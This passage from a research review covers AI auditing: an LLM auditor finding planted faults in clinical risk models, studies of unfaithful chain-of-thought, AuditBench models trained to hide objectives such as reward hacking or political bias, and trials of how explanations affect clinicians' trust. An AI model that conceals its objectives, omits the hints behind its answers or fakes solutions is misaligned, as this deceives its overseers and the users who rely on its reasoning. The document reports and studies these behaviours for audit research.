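The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had query access only, so it could write code that sent invented patients to a model and read the predictions, but it could not see the weights or any patient data. Liu and Yang gave the models random names and fixed the scoring rules before the first audit. They also checked that each faulty copy returned output in the same format as its clean original on every call, so that an error message could not reveal the fault. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions with a median length of 16 minutes.

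A program did the scoring. For example, it counted a subgroup as found if GPT-6 Astra reported a shift of −0.5 or lower and the patients in both the planted and the reported groups made up at least half of either group.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits of faulty models. All three audits of each model gave the same result, so it found 23 of the 24 faults (95% interval 80% to 99%). It missed the smallest reversal, of an effect of 0.29 in log-odds, in a logistic regression, which is usually the easiest kind of model to read.

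A script Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24. They knew which kinds of fault to look for, and they gave the script a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply for itself. Even so, a hospital worried about these particular faults does not need a language model to find them.

GPT-6 Astra also had to write a surrogate for each model. Its surrogates explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's surrogates. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, so a clinician could not understand one at a glance.

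Internal access made little difference to these descriptions. When GPT-6 Astra could also read the weights of the two clean neural networks, its surrogates explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang did not repeat the comparison on faulty networks, so internal access might still help an auditor find faults.

### Long lists of problems

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models. A step or subgroup passed only if the effect averaged at least 0.25 in log-odds. They had expected no more than 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then looked at why the reports failed, using categories they chose after seeing the results.

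| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but small. Nearly all of the small effects were steps, with a median size of 0.15, which would raise a risk of 20% to about 22.5%. The output of models built from decision trees changes in steps, so an auditor can truthfully list dozens of steps. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems per audit for explainable boosting machines and 1.5 for logistic regressions.

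Reports that a known risk factor worked in the wrong direction were much less reliable. Of these, 22 passed the check and 91 failed. At least 21 of the 22 correctly reported planted reversals, so at most one other report passed. A doctor would probably find these reports the most alarming on the list.

GPT-6 Astra listed the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so a reader would not have to search a long list for it. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in six of these audits, and in 11 it was not in the model at all.

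The lists were also longer for clean models, averaging 17.3 problems against 10.0 for faulty ones, so a long list is no evidence that a model is faulty. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious fault and a hospital rejects every model for which the auditor lists a problem. At the false-positive rate in this test, the hospital would reject about 79 of the 90 clean models.

"Clean" here means only that Liu and Yang had planted no faults. A model trained on real patients' data can have faults of its own, as the pneumonia model did. Some of the problems that passed the check may deserve a doctor's attention, so the 21 audits may not all be false alarms.

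Liu and Yang suggest having a program check such an auditor's reported problems before a person reads the list. Anyone with query access can do this, but someone still has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. A threshold of 0.25 removes most of the trivial steps, but 0.3 would also have excluded a reversal as small as the one GPT-6 Astra missed.

An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Among the listed relationships that also passed a test on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for a simple regression scan.

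### Faults that nobody announces

The instructions to GPT-6 Astra did not mention planted faults, but they listed three kinds of problem to look for: subgroups with the wrong risk, effects in the wrong direction and abrupt steps. Liu and Yang had planted exactly these kinds. Most of the faults were also large, and the models had only 25 inputs, all with plain names.

Other faults would not fit the instructions. Suppose a model relies on a test that doctors usually order only once a patient is dying. The test would raise the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect, without any abrupt step or misjudged subgroup. But the model would be useless for early warnings because the test would come too late. An auditor could notice this only by asking when staff record each input.

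Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of fault to look for. They could test this by planting several unrelated kinds of fault, then giving some auditors a list of the kinds and asking others only to look for problems. Both groups would also need to audit models with no planted faults, since auditors without a list may report even more faults that aren't there.

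## Tests with hidden behaviours in language models

The stroke models that GPT-6 Astra audited took 25 named inputs and returned a single risk. A large language model can take any text and reply with any text, so an auditor cannot list its inputs and try them one at a time. Unlike the stroke models, a language model can answer questions about how it works. Its answers may be false, either because it never learned to describe its own workings accurately or because it is concealing something.

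### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what would make this text a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so replacing a step with its opposite should change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must include every important cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation. They would also like the logic to be sound, but accept that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

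Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The third side is 13, so the answer is 30. If the question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may answer 32 and present this as its own sum without mentioning the hint. An auditor can detect the omission by removing the hint and asking again. In another case, the model may write that the third side is 16 but add 13 to the other two sides, which a careful reader will notice.

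Hidden shortcuts are harder to detect. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 and found that it relied partly on memorised patterns for sums of about that size. But when they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues think only internal access can reveal omissions of this kind.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

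The usual test of such reasoning adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. In 2025 Anthropic reported giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 correct and incorrect hints and checking whether their reasoning mentioned using them. Claude's reasoning did so in about 25% of the cases where the hint had affected the answer, and R1's did so in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a similar test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The measure was

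faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint and acknowledged / answers changed by the hint.

The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key, 79% of the time, but acknowledged a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit and the judging more generous, and that the model may have changed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on it gave an average rate of 53.9%, while a method that began by searching for keywords gave 97.3%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as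 an acknowledgment.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B both acknowledged about 70% of the hints that changed their answers. But hints changed MiniMax's answer 20% of the time and Qwen's 45% of the time, so unacknowledged hints changed roughly 5% of MiniMax's answers and 14% of Qwen's.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the full reasoning, which some companies don't release.

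Models that work as agents are also influenced by documents and tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested whether models mention that they are tailoring an answer to a user's preferences. Every model mentioned this less often when the preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models, but sometimes only because they mentioned the tailoring less often when the preference came from the user's message.

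These omissions can matter to the people affected by a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that five models showed race-related bias when only the names or affiliations in job applications were changed, and that the models did not mention this bias in their reasoning. The biases that the study replicated from earlier work had effects of about 3% to 5%, too small to notice in a single application.

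*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests exaggerate unfaithfulness. It presents evidence that reasoning can carry a hint's influence to the answer without naming the hint, so the text is incomplete but not made up afterwards. The paper's own detector missed 69% of acknowledgments. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But an auditor needs to know that the hint mattered, and reasoning that never names it does not help with that.

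### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. This shows that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to measure how often, since the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

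Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game thousands of times. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours. One version always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model then received weaker training and the other stronger training to make it less likely to admit the behaviour.

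The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the guesses matched that behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
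| None | Query | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | Query | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with a helper | Query | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper | Query | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | Query | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated safety tests | Query | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

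The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies. Without it, the same three techniques were useless to the agent.

The five internal tools helped only with some models. Among models given the weaker training against admitting their hidden behaviours, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered success by almost four percentage points on average. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training. For these, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

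In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation through chat alone in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder to pick out the model's internal features, it found the bias in eight. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. But with two of the query-based tools with a helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so it did not need access to the model's internals.

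Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Agents that read the records of safety tests questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and often pursued ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have. In another case, features related to programming contest formats were evidence that the model faked solutions to impossible problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

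Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might use the same tools better. The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty and every model has a planted behaviour. AuditBench therefore can't show whether its auditor would list problems in a clean language model, as GPT-6 Astra did for most of the clean stroke models it audited.

### When asking the model is enough

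A tool that reads a model's internal values may seem useful only because the auditor asked the model poor questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what a model would reveal when asked, so that they could separate the tool's benefit from the effect of poor questioning. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts. Each copy followed a randomly chosen decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

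A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. For example, a model might report a policy violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. If it had learned to give a false explanation, it would instead cite the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request as its reasons.

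The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, one other kind of evidence about them. It used this to write a rule, which another model applied to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of new cases in which the rule gave the same decision as the audited model.

| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | False explanations |
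|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves correctly, no internal tool did better than their explanations. In the other two groups, the gradient and a refinement of it, relevance patching, added about 3 to 5 points, while the other internal tools made little or no difference. No auditor received both an explanation and an internal tool, so the experiment didn't test whether a tool would add anything to a correct explanation.

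Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the output of the internal tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the evidence in brackets together with X, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the other evidence. If the explanation and the observed decisions already settle every new case, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction.

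The proof starts from a perfect predictor, which always chooses the more likely answer. Its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between its probability and one half. New evidence can raise this accuracy only by changing the probability, so the gain is at most the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the size of the change in terms of the amount of information.

The limit is loose unless I is close to zero. A gain of 5 points requires I to be at least 0.005 in natural units, and an even yes-or-no decision contains 0.693. So the formula does not rule out a 5-point gain from a tool that supplies less than 1% of the missing information. The formula also assumes an auditor who uses all the evidence perfectly. A real auditor can benefit from a tool that only presents known information more conveniently, or can do worse because a tool is confusing, as happened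 with circuit tracing when explanations were correct.

The scores that each tool gave to the facts help explain why gradients helped when most other tools did not. Zhong and colleagues examined these scores in one of the three sets of decisions. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate values into predicted words, it accounted for about 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. The logit lens therefore showed mostly that the model had registered a fact, such as the brand of a car, not that it used the fact to decide.

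Even relevance patching was better at identifying the relevant facts than at recovering the rule. For rules with four facts, every auditor's accuracy was between 56% and 61%, because ten decisions reveal little about the exact cut-offs. A simple program, written with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees, used only the ten decisions but scored 77.1% on the models without training in explanation, almost as high as the auditor with gradients.

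Zhong and colleagues say that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder audits. The warning is reasonable, but the setting was also unusually restrictive because the auditor could not choose its own test cases. An auditor with ordinary query access could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, which would identify many of the relevant facts without any tool for inspecting the model's internals.

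### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Researchers don't plant the odd mistakes that language models make in everyday use, so they have no known cause to check an explanation against. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether tools for examining a model's internals help an auditor make such predictions.

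One case was a short computer function that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds a second number. With 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, usually by saying it ended near 10. The function called the two numbers "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies, so the names had misled it.

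Karvonen and colleagues collected such cases automatically. One model searched for unexpected behaviour in replies to prompts that mostly came from real conversations. It then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and sampled 30 new replies for each edit. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed by at most 15.

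Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. With only the conversation to read, it scored an AUC of 0.814. It did no better with any of three interpretability tools: 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about internal values), and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder, the method Anthropic used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6. None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

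The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described the cause for three of 479 true claims. Its output could also mislead the auditor. When Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, it chose a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the auditor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

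Karvonen and colleagues did not let the auditor change the prompt or the internal values, because that would amount to running the experiment it had to predict. They tested only tools that describe internal values. They did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of internal tool that helped in the experiments with hidden decision rules, so it might still help with ordinary behaviour.

People often recommend internal tools for suggesting explanations, even if the tools cannot confirm them. To test this use, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders, including the early Claude that answered English messages in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The models were helped by clear descriptions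 from someone who already knew the cause, but the result suggests that auditors need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them.

The same procedure exposed false reasoning in a model with no planted hint. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

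Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B did this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But a different model, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. So the training gave no evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own workings, which would have been a reason to trust its explanations of itself over an outsider's.

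### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

With internal tools, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that appear even in unrelated conversations. Karvonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. Auditors could find the word by reading which concepts were active just before the model replied and picking out any that did not appear in the conversation. This would not have worked for Gemma's programming mistake, because the names that caused it, "max" and "min", were in the prompt.

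The AuditBench results also suggest that an auditing technique's success depends on how the hidden behaviour was planted. Having the model continue plain text, with a helper, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, probably because the task resembled their training. It was far less useful with models trained on conversations. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only models trained on documents, they would have greatly overestimated how well the technique works in general.

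But the ordinary behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied are also a poor substitute for hidden objectives. Their method selects behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of replies and that an edit to the prompt can change. It would miss a concealed aim that a model acted on once in ten thousand conversations. The planted models at least resist questioning, but someone trained them to, and a model that developed its own reasons for concealment might leave different traces.

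As in the image tests, the scoring can also penalise a real discovery, because Llama already had behaviours before researchers planted any. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble.

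## What experts ask for, and what explanations do to their decisions

An auditor can spend hours examining a model and testing each suspicion, but a physician or loan officer usually has only a few minutes to accept or reject one piece of advice about one case. In interviews, specialists in this position often say they want an explanation with the advice. Researchers have also measured how explanations affect their decisions, and the results are less favourable than the interviews suggest.

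### What specialists say would persuade them

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, most of them data scientists, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. A data scientist who worked on models for intensive care doubted that a hospital could use a black-box model, because clinicians would not want to use one that nobody had explained to them. Another interviewee, whose company's model helps doctors choose procedures for lung cancer patients, said that physicians nearly always ask for the reasons behind a prediction.

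The interviewees wanted these reasons for several purposes other than checking whether the model was right. Physicians wanted to know what they could change about the patient. Bank representatives wanted to be able to tell customers why the model had refused them a loan, and preferably give them a hint about how to get approved. One chief technology officer pointed out that people cannot learn from a model that predicts better than they do unless it gives its reasons.

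The data scientists also needed to tell colleagues how far to trust a model and when it might fail. They were uneasy about using the common explanation methods for this. One data scientist at a financial company had found that LIME gave very different results from run to run.

Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability at work, so practitioners who care about it are probably overrepresented in their sample. Most of what they learned about physicians came from people who build models for physicians.

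In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while each tried out a model on invented patient records. The model uses an applicant's questionnaires to estimate which treatment fits, with options for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. The psychologists liked seeing which answers counted for and against each treatment, because they reason about patients in a similar way. They also liked plots showing how uncertain the model's estimates were, because they expect such decisions to be ambiguous.

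Even with these features, the psychologists would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a warning when a patient might be suicidal. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed. Explanations can supply only part of what they asked for, which included reasons, stated limits and validation results. But the interviewers asked specifically about explainability and uncertainty, so the answers don't show how much weight the psychologists would have given to explanations unprompted.

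Validation results can change attitudes too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. In one, clinicians trusted a system more after learning its performance figures.

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and caught errors

Researchers who test explanations measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often they follow the model's advice. Joint accuracy is how often the person and the model together reach the right decision. Error detection is how often the person rejects wrong advice.

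The last three are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a doctor must answer yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, r₁ the share of right advice that the doctor accepts, and r₀ the share of wrong advice that the doctor accepts. Then

joint accuracy = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − r₀).

If a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor accepts 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, their joint accuracy is 77%. Suppose an explanation then makes the doctor accept more of the model's advice, whether right or wrong, raising the two rates to 90% and 60%. Joint accuracy rises to 85%, although the doctor catches 40% of the model's errors instead of 50%. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will look like an improvement, even if it doesn't help them recognize when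 the model is wrong.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it requires a high r₁ and a low r₀. A study can measure it only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers report the two rates separately.

Stated trust is a poor substitute for these rates, because a rise or fall on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence of what clinicians will do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases each, with 10 right and 11 wrong recommendations. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones. Many of them evidently felt less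 sure about a piece of bad advice and followed it anyway. The study was a small pilot and did not compare different explanations.

Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 asked people to report their own trust, and only six checked whether trust matched the quality of the advice. Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, but only five measured all three.

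### A trial with deliberately biased advice

A good way to test whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model is to give them one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to receive the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to receive the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reported.

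Jabbour and colleagues asked each clinician to read up to nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Two cases came without AI, which HealthDay (2023) describes as the baseline. Six others included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The explanations were images that marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction.

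Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy, and explanations may have improved it slightly more, but the uncertainty ranges for the two gains overlap widely. The biased model reduced accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. With explanations, the loss was about two points smaller, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not rule out a modest protective effect, but even a 7.2-point effect would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

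This is direct evidence against using such images as a safeguard. Clinicians could have seen that the marked region had nothing to do with the disease and ignored the prediction, but too few did so to make a clear difference. The cases were written descriptions in a survey, and clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully or have less time to look.

### What the reviews count as a benefit

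The largest collection of evidence on medical images seems much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table gives the results of the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
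|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the studies that measured diagnostic decisions found an improvement. But some of these studies compared clinicians who had AI and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. One improvement that Ud Din and colleagues cite came from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the extra 0.8 points from the map were not statistically significant. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the map, 31% were changes to a wrong answer.

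Many of the studies were also small. Of the 51, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The results for heatmaps were less favourable in these eight. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and GradCAM heatmaps while they treated real patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians looked for breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. As the detail increased, the clinicians did not trust the system more, they understood it less, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

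Heatmaps did better in surveys. In a low-risk study, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated GradCAM heatmaps highly for understanding and trust, but the researchers did not measure whether the heatmaps changed any diagnosis.

Jackson and colleagues were stricter, including only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The share that found an improvement is 38%, compared with 68% in the other set of results, though the two are not strictly comparable because this review covers more than images.

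### How often researchers tested wrong advice

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had misclassified or by comparing accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 of 45 studies analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. So most of the evidence does not show whether an explanation helps clinicians judge the model or makes them agree with it more.

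For example, the 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a real improvement, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, which they acknowledge as a limitation. So a was 1 in the formula above, and every increase in agreement counted as an increase in accuracy.

Where researchers did include wrong advice, explanations often failed to protect people from it. In one of the six imaging studies, which deliberately included misclassified cases in its test, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, whatever form the explanation took. In another, with six clinicians, explanations made them more confident in both right and wrong predictions. Results from such small groups are imprecise, but a larger experiment had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 92 radiologists made 2,760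 decisions, and heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The study's researchers drew the explanations by hand, so a poor explanation method cannot be the reason.

Three of the studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that explanations lowered performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its errors. But a few found that explanations made clinicians trust wrong advice less.

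One possible reason for the failures is that clinicians don't examine explanations more carefully when the AI's recommendation is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and the patients' data. They then prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, with recommendations from an AI that were sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians looked at the explanations no more when the recommendations were unsafe than when they were safe.

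### False trust in a language model's explanations

Unlike a heatmap, a language model's explanation takes no training to read. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school and could follow an argument about a problem but usually could not solve it themselves.

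Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

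Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the notation used above,

false trust = (1 − a) × r₀ / [a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀].

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
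| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that the people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers.

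They also write that two-sided arguments were the only explanation to improve both acceptance rates, but the summaries also improved both, by less. Two-sided arguments had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, about seven points below the group without explanations. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

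False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong, and the researchers had set the error rate at 50%. If people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with two-sided arguments. A company could therefore report very low false trust for a good model even if users accepted half of its errors.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, but the full reasoning in only 56.5%. Yet another model had written the argument afterwards, so it was plausible without being a record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer. Participants' feeling that they understood the model was, if anything, a sign that they were judging its answers less accurately. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers,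 and only 55.8% of their judgments were right, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

### Whether people learn to predict the model

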